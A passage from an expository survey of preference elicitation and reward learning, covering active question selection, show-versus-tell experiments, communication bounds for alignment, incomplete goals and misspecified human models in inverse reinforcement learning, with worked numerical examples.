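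A less drastic change is to ignore differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that choosing questions by information gain aims to determine every weight, though many different weights lead to the same actions. Their method lets a designer define which reward functions count as equivalent, such as those that rank all behaviours in the same order, and selects only the questions needed to tell the rest apart. It outperformed information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive-robotics task and a language task with real data. How well it guards against serious mistakes depends on the designer's definition, since two rankings can differ over something trivial.

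### Asking about what the teaching missed

An assistant that chooses questions based on its own uncertainty will choose badly if it is confident in a false belief. Merker and colleagues address this problem for robots that have already seen demonstrations.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The paper models her behaviour using two numbers for each feature of the task, such as the distance to the laptop: a weight for how much she cares about it, and β for how carefully she attended to it. Her behaviour depends only on the product of the two, so the robot can't tell whether she didn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

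The robot can at least detect that one of these is true. It measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next, since people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate many demonstrators, some who care about a given feature and some who ignore it, and record the variation in each case. If the variation in her demonstrations is five times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop as from someone who cares about it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she ignored it by five.

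Features that have nothing to do with the task also vary a lot. To avoid pointless questions about them, the robot uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to identify the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. Narrowing the list also saves computing time, because the robot considers every possible set of neglected features, and eight features have 256 such sets while four have only 16.

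In the May paper, the robot named the neglected feature and asked for more demonstrations. When twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, it helped slightly. The extra demonstrations raised the robot's score by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole gap between the best and worst paths. The score fell by 0.018 when people demonstrated again without guidance, and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's own attempt.

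In *Asking Smarter Questions*, which followed in October, the robot uses the same diagnosis to correct its beliefs before asking anything. Suppose the demonstrations have left it with these estimates of how much each distance matters, give or take one standard deviation:

| Distance to | Diagnosis | Estimate from demonstrations | Corrected belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
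| Person | Neglected | 0.05 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

If the true weight for the person is 0.6, the original estimate is more than five standard deviations away, and the robot would use its first few questions to correct its overconfidence. After the correction, nearly all its uncertainty is about the person, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to show her two paths that differ in how close they come to someone. The robot queries the language model ten times about the apple, and its certainty that the apple's weight is zero depends on how many replies call the apple irrelevant. If all ten do, it is as certain of that weight as it typically is of the well-taught ones, and if only six do, it is less certain.

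The robot also tells her which feature it is uncertain about and asks her to focus on it when she compares the paths. It then interprets her choice as if she had based it on that feature alone.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, in which an arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. In each of 20 cases, a simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The robot was then scored on how good the 20 paths it rated highest were under the person's true reward function. On average, the corrected beliefs beat standard information gain by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain in any case was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when the person had neglected both how close the utensil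 came to someone and whether it pointed at them. The averages are a better guide to what the method usually adds.

Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding false confidence about the neglected ones. The robot sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, so it discarded a good estimate and started with a lower score.

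The explanations worked less well in simulation. When the person had neglected just one feature, the robot's score rose over the first few questions and then declined. The squares of the robot's weights can add up to at most 1, so if the neglected feature's weight grows to 0.8, the squares of the others can add up to at most 0.36. When every answer is about one feature, the robot learns that the feature matters but not how to balance it against the rest.

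### The user study

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene. Each tried the original and corrected beliefs, both with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with the person.

The corrected beliefs and the explanation each improved the robot's score (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped by a similar amount alone, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier to answer when the robot explained them, and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with about 25 without the explanation.

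They didn't clearly prefer the explanations, though. Their rankings of the four combinations showed no significant difference. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features for themselves.

The study shows that people can give useful answers to such questions under favourable conditions. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test the detection step. Participants gave no demonstrations. A simulated teacher had produced the flawed ones, and the robot started with the same resulting beliefs for every participant. The experimenters also told participants what the robot should aim for, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences.

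Participants watched simulated paths side by side and chose between them. Merker and colleagues explain that a real arm can't safely carry out arbitrary paths, and that a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. Reward functions learned from comparisons of only acceptable behaviour score bad behaviour too highly. An assistant that learns by offering options may need a simulator, because it has to show people things they would reject.

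To see whether questions take less effort than demonstrations, Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings with those from the May study. Physical demand was much lower for questions, at 3.8 compared with 31.7. Excluding physical demand, workload was 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference well within chance. The comparison used two separate groups of 12 people, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no evidence that choosing between two paths takes less thought than demonstrating one.

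### Questions in ordinary language

Comparisons let a person say only which option she prefers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposes that a language model instead interview her with free-form questions and infer her preferences from the replies, a method it calls generative active task elicitation. People writing a prompt have to think of everything relevant themselves, and they often can't because their preferences are vague and they lack full insight into them. An interviewer can raise points they would have missed.

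A free-form answer can also carry more information. If the assistant asks "What would you like to drink?", the person in the earlier example can name any of the eight options. If she is right 90 per cent of the time and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven, her answer supplies 2.25 bits, more than four times as much as a yes/no answer of the same reliability. She can also say "cocoa", which no sequence of questions about tea, coffee, milk and flasks would have revealed. The assistant has to be able to add cocoa to its list, and the extra information is useful only if the assistant understands her reply as she meant it.

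Choosing such questions by information gain is harder than choosing which two paths to compare. The assistant would need to estimate how likely each reply is under each set of preferences, and the possible replies and preferences have no clear limits. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines the two approaches. MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to help select comparisons and make them easier to answer. Another option, used by Peng and colleagues (2024), is to have the person pick a path and also say which features made it better.

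Merker and colleagues use the language model more narrowly, to identify which features are worth asking about, and choose the question by calculating information gain. This makes the language model's mistakes easier to trace, but they can still do harm. If the model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot initially assigns a fairly high probability to the feature not mattering, so it is unlikely to ask about it.

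### When to stop asking

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that even an ideal assistant should leave some of a person's preferences unknown, because every question takes some thought to answer.

The drinks example shows where the limit might lie. Suppose the right drink is worth 10 to her and any other is worth nothing. Asking each of the three questions once gives her the right drink 73 per cent of the time. Repeating each question until one answer leads by two raises this to 96 per cent. That is worth an extra 2.3 to her, but takes 4.3 more questions on average. The shorter plan is therefore the better of the two if she values the time and bother of each question at more than about 0.54.

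Long interviews may also make people careless. If tiredness lowers a person's reliability from 90 to 70 per cent, each yes/no answer supplies at most 0.12 bits, and learning 3 bits takes at least 25 questions instead of six. An assistant that still assumes 90 per cent reliability will also be overconfident: after two matching answers it will be 99 per cent sure, when 84 per cent would be justified.

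Leading questions are harder to guard against, because asking again doesn't help. Suppose she prefers her coffee black but politely says yes whenever the assistant asks, "Shall I add milk as usual?" After two such answers, the assistant will be 99 per cent sure that she takes milk, because it treats the answers as independent evidence even though her politeness affects both. Telling people to focus on one feature carries a milder form of this risk, since they may give that feature more weight than they otherwise would.

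### How much communication alignment needs

Better questions can reduce the effort, but there is a limit to how far. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation between N agents, who may be people or AI systems. They exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their estimates for each objective differ by no more than ε. Even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which every method needs at least on the order of

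M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

With one person and one assistant, N² is a constant. The minimum then grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and each halving of the permitted error adds a fixed amount per objective. Ordinary measurement works the same way. Placing a weight between 0 and 1 in one of 1,024 equal intervals takes 10 bits, so ten weights take 100 bits. At 0.53 bits per answer, that requires at least 188 yes/no questions.

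Nayebi proves higher minimums for narrower classes of method. One of them applies when the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way and each bit of a message can shift the odds only by a limited factor. An answer that is right 90 per cent of the time, for example, shifts them by a factor of nine. The minimum is then on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are and D is the number of possible situations. A world described by 30 yes/no facts has more than a billion situations, so even a slight initial disagreement could make the conversation impossibly long.

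The data-compression scheme by Juba and colleagues is more encouraging. It handled large disagreements between sender and receiver with few extra bits and without reconciling their beliefs, because the receiver only had to identify the meaning the sender intended. An assistant may therefore do better to ask about the decision at hand than to try to share the person's whole view of the world.

Nayebi similarly concludes that people should agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. In a longer version of the work, Nayebi (2025) also suggests looking for strategies that keep the number of situations to consider from exploding.

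These are worst-case results, so a particular person and assistant may need far fewer bits. An assistant trained on much human writing may also start with beliefs close to the person's, which would make ν small. The bounds also measure bits rather than the effort she spends producing them. Choosing one word out of a thousand can convey about 10 bits, as much as 19 yes/no answers at 90 per cent reliability, and may take her no longer than one yes/no answer.

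## Showing, telling and choosing compared in experiments

Supporters of the four approaches disagree about which channel conveys the most for the effort and which is least affected by a misreading. To settle this, researchers need a way to compare a demonstration with an instruction or an answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one that treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options.

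### A common formula

When someone picks one of two paths on a screen, her options are in plain view. When she demonstrates a path, her options are all the paths she could have shown, although nobody lists them. To learn from either, the assistant needs to know what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for:

| What she does | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
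| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a path | Every path she could have shown | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
| Gives an instruction | Everything she could have said | Any path that fits the words, all equally likely |
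| Writes a goal | Every goal she could have written | What a robot pursuing that goal would do |

The noisy-choice formula then covers every row:

probability of choosing option c, if the true reward function is r = exp(β × R(c, r)) / (sum of exp(β × R(c′, r)) over all options c′)

Here R(c, r) is the average reward, under r, of the behaviour that c stands for. The sentence "don't go over the water" has no reward of its own, so its R(c, r) is the average reward of the routes that avoid the water.

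Jeon and colleagues also justify this formula by supposing that an assistant knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. The formula gives the probabilities that require no further assumptions, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

A designer can use the formula to measure different channels in bits. Suppose there are eight routes to a table, each equally likely to be the owner's favourite, and the favourite is worth 3 more to her than any other. With β = 1, asking her to compare two of the routes yields 0.18 bits on average, because her favourite is usually neither of them. If she demonstrates a route, she shows her favourite 74 per cent of the time, which yields 1.45 bits. Demonstration is therefore more efficient unless it takes her more than eight times the effort of a comparison. But this assumes that the assistant knows which routes she had in mind,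 which it can't observe.

These figures also assume a person who behaves as the formula predicts, so the question needs experiments with real people.

### Past choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of telling an AI agent how to gamble on someone's behalf. They analysed 267 adults in the United States, after excluding people who had written nothing informative or had pasted text into their instructions. Each person made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an agent that would face similar choices. They could consult their earlier choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions.

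They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agent's predictions. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Its predictions could decide a person's bonus, so everyone had a reason to inform it well. It predicted this share of the new choices correctly:

| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
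| Two of the person's choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The agent was right 65 per cent of the time with no information. Choices raised that by nine points, half as much again as the six points gained from instructions. Two choices on the harder questions were enough to match the instructions.

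Claude's own instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so text can convey most of the information in the choices. People seem to have trouble writing such text, and their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but GPT's own instructions did no better than people's. GPT reached 74 per cent when it read Claude's instructions instead, which again suggests that the problem was the quality of the writing.

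Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, with ties for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest for people whose decisions departed most from standard economic theory. One such departure is to prefer a sure prize to a good chance of a larger one, then reverse that preference when both chances shrink in the same proportion. Each person could make up to four such reversals in the lotteries. For each reversal a person made, predictions from instructions were 4.1 points less accurate, compared with 2.6 points for predictions from choices. People who made no reversals communicated about equally well either way. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who made reversals had more complicated preferences, which were harder to put into words.

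People couldn't reliably tell which channel worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent when asked which should act for them, which was not significantly better than guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that they misjudged how well the agents would do.

The study is good evidence that a few choices can convey as much as a written paragraph, but it doesn't directly compare the effort each takes. Choices are especially efficient when a person has already made them for other reasons, since they then take no extra effort. The study provides less evidence about robustness, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A written rule might extend better to decisions unlike any the person had already made.

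### Teaching with words and by example

Demonstrations and language have met more directly in games where one person teaches another. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had learners steer a robot for eight seconds at a time to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only shapes and colours, while the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Some teachers could also see the shapes and colours, and others couldn't. The 164 pairs had these average scores after ten rounds:

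| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also averaged 59, so typed messages barely helped when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher had that view. People who could see the values for themselves averaged 168, so even the better teachers left a lot untaught.

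Learners also learned different things from the two channels. Those who received messages from a teacher with the full view learned that circles of one colour were the most valuable. Those who watched demonstrations learned more generally that circles were good, but missed how much colour mattered.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) then varied the difficulty of the lesson. Objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds, each worth +1 or −1. The easiest rules for an object's value depended on one feature, such as colour. Harder rules combined features, so that solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones might be worth +1 and the rest −1.

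In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the rule. In the fitted model, language raised the odds of classifying a kind of object correctly by a factor of about 1.2 for the easiest rules, 2.3 for the middle ones and 3.6 for the hardest. A short phrase can pick out one of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide eight kinds of object into good and bad, but a learner who watches a teacher collect five solid pink triangles has to guess whether the colour, the shape or the fill matters. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

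In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, half of the teachers could not see the features. This made teaching by language much less effective, but not teaching by demonstration. The teachers who could not see the features could still have described every object by its position, and one did so in every round. Most of them wrote more than the teachers who could see the features but taught less.

Participants also rated how difficult they found the game. With the middle rules, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners found it hard to work out what the demonstrations meant. With language, both found the game easy if the teacher could see the features and hard otherwise. Demonstration may therefore be an efficient way for a person to teach a machine, since it leaves most of the effort to the learner, but only if the machine can work out what the demonstrations mean.

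### Whether demonstration is the more robust channel

The teaching games partly support Hadfield-Menell's claim on AXRP that demonstration is more robust than an agreed code. In the 2023 experiment with hidden features, 75 per cent of demonstrations earned the highest possible score, with no significant difference between teachers who could see the features and those who couldn't. Teachers could demonstrate by playing well, regardless of what the learner saw.

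But language failed less badly than the inverted codes he worried about. In the 2020 game, pairs who lacked a shared view scored the same as learners without a teacher, not worse. Those teachers knew they couldn't see the colours, so they wrote messages such as "top left corner is the best" instead. The games didn't test the most dangerous kind of mismatch, which is one that neither side notices, as when both say "left" but mean opposite directions.

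Learners taught by demonstration oversimplified complicated rules, and simulations suggest two more weaknesses of the method. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that, among neural networks that learned to teach one another from scratch, teaching through language worked better when teachers were incompetent, and learners who relied on demonstrations failed when they had little data. Programs that invent their own signals are weak evidence about people, but the result about incompetent teachers makes sense, because a demonstration is informative only if the demonstrator is competent, whereas a bad driver can still say where she wants to go.

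Hadfield-Menell's claim therefore holds best when a person and an assistant may lack a shared vocabulary or view of the task. It is much weaker when the preference is complicated, the demonstrator is unskilled or there are few demonstrations.

### Saying what to do or what is good

A person using language can give an instruction, which names an action, or a description, which tells the listener how good or bad some feature is. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) showed in *How to talk so AI will learn* that the better choice depends on how many decisions the listener will make before hearing from the speaker again.

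In their example, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and blue subtracts 2, while being red or plain makes no difference. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch of three. If the tourist will visit H patches, beginning with one the guide can see, then

value of a message = (1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a random patch

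Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a plain blue one worth −2. The tourist takes messages literally. Told to pick a certain mushroom, he picks it wherever he finds it and otherwise picks at random. Told what a feature is worth, he favours mushrooms accordingly, with β = 3. His average reward per patch is then:

| Patches he will visit | "Pick the spotted red one" | "Spots are worth +1" | "Green is worth +2" |
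|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

The instruction is best for a single patch, but it helps little in patches without that mushroom. On a long trip, the guide should mention green, even though the visible patch has no green mushrooms and the tourist will have to guess which mushroom to pick there. In the simulations by Sumers and colleagues, the best speaker likewise switches from advice about the visible patch to facts that are useful everywhere as trips get longer. On short trips, instructions have a larger advantage when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because a single description is then less likely to identify the best one.

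People made a similar switch. The analysis included 99 participants, who each chose messages from menus for 28 tourists. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four. They also tended to tell the truth even when exaggerating would have helped more. For instance, exaggerating the value of spots to +2 would make a literal tourist more likely to pick spotted mushrooms.

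Sumers and colleagues then tested how much different listeners could learn from the 2,772 messages. Picking at random in new patches would earn 0 on average, and always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener, which worked out what the guide must know to have sent that message, earned 0.93 if it knew how many patches the guide had in mind. A pragmatic listener that had to infer this number from the message earned 0.94. It could infer the number because an instruction suggests a short trip and a description suggests a longer one.

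Two other pragmatic listeners assumed a fixed number of patches, which was often wrong. They still earned more than the literal listener, at 0.83 and 0.91. In the coloured-tile data, by contrast, a pragmatic robot did no better than a literal one, even with people who were teaching. But the literal listener was easier to beat here because it learned from an instruction only what to do about one mushroom. The researchers had also tuned the pragmatic listeners to the same messages.

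The experiment shows that a message's efficiency depends on how much the assistant will do unsupervised. It tests robustness only to mistakes about how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Participants chose from fixed menus, and every listener knew what each option meant, so no one could misunderstand the wording.

### Using more than one channel

With the formula of Jeon and colleagues, an assistant can combine channels by updating its belief on each piece of feedback in turn. It can also treat the person's choice of channel as evidence, much as the listener did when it inferred the length of the trip from the type of message.

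The mushroom study offers the clearest evidence that combining language with experience can work better than using either alone. Sumers and colleagues let simulated learners start with what they had inferred from one message and continue by trial and error. Over 25 picks, a learner with no message lost 12.1 points compared with always picking the best mushroom. The loss fell to 10.2 points when the learner read the message literally, and to 9.6 when it read the message pragmatically and inferred the length of the trip. A learner that used the same pragmatic reading but never learned from experience would lose roughly 25 × (1.75 − 0.94), or about 20 points.

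In their 2020 study, Sumers and colleagues propose starting with demonstrations to convey the general idea and then using language to correct the details. They didn't test this, but their results make it plausible because each method conveyed what the other missed.

Combining channels can also make predictions worse if the assistant relies on the wrong one. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both a person's choices and her instructions. For Claude, the two sources led to different predictions in 25 per cent of cases, and it followed the instructions in 67 per cent of those. GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent of its own conflicting cases.

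The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how favouring the instructions affects Claude's accuracy. Each question had only two answers, so exactly one source was right whenever they conflicted. Claude was three points more accurate overall with choices than with instructions, so the choices must have been right in about 56 per cent of its conflicts. If Claude sided with the instructions in 67 per cent of conflicts without being able to tell which source was right, its overall accuracy would be about 72 per cent, below the 74 per cent it achieved from choices alone. If it could always tell, its accuracy would be about 85 per cent.

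## What goes wrong when the machine's assumptions are incomplete

An assistant that trusts the wrong source about someone's next gamble gets a few more predictions wrong. Wrong assumptions do much more damage when an assistant keeps acting on them, or when they lead it to conclude the opposite of what the evidence supports. Theorists have worked out how bad some of these errors can get, and other researchers have looked for ways an assistant could notice them.

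### Goals that leave something out

Written goals are rarely complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to business contracts, which routinely fail to cover every situation, and argues that researchers should plan for a permanent gap between what a system pursues and what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when that gap becomes harmful.

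In this model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. Her written goal mentions only some of the attributes, and a robot maximizes the score on that goal.

For example, suppose a robot divides 16 litres of water a day between a woman's tomatoes and her herbs. Each doubling of the water for either bed is worth 1 to her, so her total is log₂(litres for tomatoes) + log₂(litres for herbs). Most of the water currently goes to the herbs, and her written goal mentions only the tomatoes. As the robot moves water across, the scores change like this:

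| Tomatoes | Herbs | Score on her written goal | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 litres | 14 litres | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 litres | 8 litres | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 14 litres | 2 litres | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 15 litres | 1 litre | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 15.99 litres | 0.01 litres | 4.0 | −2.6 |

The robot helps at first because the tomatoes were short of water. Beyond the even split, each gain in tomatoes brings a larger loss in herbs. The last step in the table raises the robot's score by less than 0.1 and lowers her total by more than 6.

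Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete goal of this kind eventually leads to such a loss, whatever path the robot takes, under two conditions:

- Extreme changes are always either impossible or bad for her. Formally, for every number u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to her is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough.

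Her total then ends up below any chosen level u, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough for that u. If the tap always gives the herbs at least 1 litre, she ends up with 3.9, a modest loss, but her loss has no limit if the tap can close almost completely. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee. The guarantee would fail if every litre were worth the same to her in either bed, because moving water between them would not change her total.

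In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Its designers care about all four but write a goal that includes only two. Whichever two they pick, the total rises at first and eventually falls below its starting point. The theorem covers only where the process ends, not how soon the losses begin.

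### Leaving things alone and checking in

One remedy is for the robot to keep everything that the goal doesn't mention unchanged. Any gain on the written goal is then a real gain. But this is difficult, because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. It also rules out useful trades. In the garden, the robot could never give the tomatoes more water, because all 16 litres are already in use.

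Another remedy is for the person to revise the goal at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing on its own, because a robot might destroy the herbs immediately for a tiny gain in tomatoes. If she has to plan for that robot, her best option is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, so all the water it takes from the herbs goes to the tomatoes. She should then name the attributes on which a little more of the resource would be worth most to her. With 2 litres on the tomatoes and 14 on the herbs, an extra drop is worth seven times as much on the tomatoes, so she names the tomatoes and stops the robot when the two beds get equal water. Each step is sure to help her as long as she checks often compared with how quickly the robot changes things.

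With many attributes, this procedure can stop short of the best outcome. Assuming diminishing returns, combining the two remedies makes the outcome converge on the best state she could have. At each check, she names the attribute that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would benefit least, and the robot holds the rest constant. This asks a lot of her, because at every check she has to judge how much she would value a little more of each attribute. The robot also has to let her change its goal.

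### Options the person never had

An assistant can have the right features and still misread the person's behaviour if it is wrong about what else she could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. An assistant that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller pack will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

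This kind of error can even reverse what an assistant learns. Suppose a woman who avoids salt finds only two soups left on the shelf, one with 3 grams of salt and one with 4, and buys the one with 3. Her assistant starts out thinking that she is equally likely to enjoy salt or avoid it, with each gram worth +1 or −1 to her, and uses the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. What it concludes depends on which soups it thinks she saw:

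| Soups the assistant thinks were on the shelf | Probability it gives to her enjoying salt |
|---|---|
| 3 g and 4 g (correct) | 27% |
| 1 g and 3 g | 88% |
| 1 g, 3 g and 4 g | 69% |
| 1 g, 3 g, 4 g and 5 g | 44% |

She chose the better of two bad options, but in the second row her choice is the worst option on the assistant's list, so the assistant concludes the opposite of the truth. Adding saltier soups to the list reduces the error, because the assistant can then see that she turned some of them down.

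To compare such errors, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing the best route available to her on each of four grids containing lava. They then measured the robot's loss, which is how much worse it did by her true reward function than it would have done with the correct list of her options. A negative loss means the error happened to help.

| Where the best option was | The robot's list compared with hers | Average loss |
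|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Shorter | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Longer | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Each had options the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Longer | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Each had options the other lacked | 2.06 |

The last row is the soup case. The median loss there was zero, as it was for every kind of error, so the high average comes from rare, large losses. The worst loss was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above.

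Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows cancel out exactly. Suppose that a person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and that the robot is as likely to mistake the first list for the second as the second for the first. The robot gains from one mistake exactly what it loses from the other, so its average loss is zero. A particular mistake can still do harm, and in practice one kind of mistake may be more common, as when an assistant works from a shop's full catalogue and always assumes the person had more options than they did.

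Freedman and colleagues still suggest leaning towards longer lists because they make the disastrous case less likely. They sampled most of their lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one test with a more human bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot drew a very wrong conclusion from her choice and lost 0.67. It could have detected its mistake only if she had chosen a route missing from its list.

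### How exact a human model has to be

Assistants can misjudge other things about people too, as when a robot mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an assistant can make about people and still learn the right reward function from unlimited observations. An assistant that assumes people never make mistakes can't afford to be wrong about this at all. The noisy-choice formula is more forgiving, but how forgiving depends on what the assistant needs to learn:

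- To find the behaviour that is best for her, it is enough that she takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally.
- To rank all behaviours correctly, which matters when the best one isn't available, the assistant can be wrong about β but about nothing else.

Neither guarantee holds if the machine is wrong about how the person's actions affect the world or how heavily she discounts the future. Suppose that cake is worth 100 to her and a biscuit 99.5, and that waiting an hour multiplies the value of anything by 0.99. Offered a biscuit now or cake in an hour, she leans towards the biscuit, because 99.5 is more than 99. Her assistant has the right value for the biscuit but assumes that waiting an hour multiplies value by 0.996, so it calculates that cake is worth 99/0.996, or about 99.4. When both are ready at the same time, it serves her the biscuit,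 although she would prefer the cake.

These results required the assistant to get the best behaviour or the ranking exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether small errors in the assistant's assumptions have only small effects. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all behaviours identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Even the slightest error about how people discount the future can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. They add that published estimates of discounting vary widely.

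Small errors about behaviour itself can be worse. For any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, an arbitrarily small error can lead to a distance close to 1. For example, in the earlier choice between coffee and tea with β = 1, someone who values coffee 0.01 more than tea picks coffee 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. An assistant whose predictions are off by half a percentage point could mistake one person for the other.

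### A more hopeful theorem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a negative result. They showed that for any task in which actions vary continuously, such as steering, and any set of recorded actions, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the assistant assumes but whose preferences the assistant infers very inaccurately. The invented person differs from the assistant's model almost only in how likely they are to take precisely the recorded actions. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

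They then proved that the error stays under control if behaviour responds to preferences in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as something becomes more valuable to a person, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the learned preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

Here, the human model's error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number c measures how strongly behaviour responds to preferences. A more accurate human model therefore gives a better guarantee.

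The guarantee is more useful when c is larger. In the choice between coffee and tea with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks coffee. If the two drinks can differ in value by at most 2, then p is at most 0.88, c is about 0.105, and the bound is 19 times the model's error. If they can differ by up to 5, the bound is about 300 times the error. The bound grows because someone with a very strong preference almost always picks the same drink, so it is hard to tell from her choices how strong the preference is.

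Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were shortsighted or overestimated their control over events. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assistant's model of the players more like a program trained to imitate them, the assistant inferred more accurately where they were trying to land. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the assistant had only one number to learn in each task and the researchers had combined all ten players into a single imitator.

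### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, a slight mistake about how shortsighted someone is leads to a slight error about what she wants. Skalse and Abate conclude that the same mistake can ruin the inference, and each conclusion is correct in its own setting.

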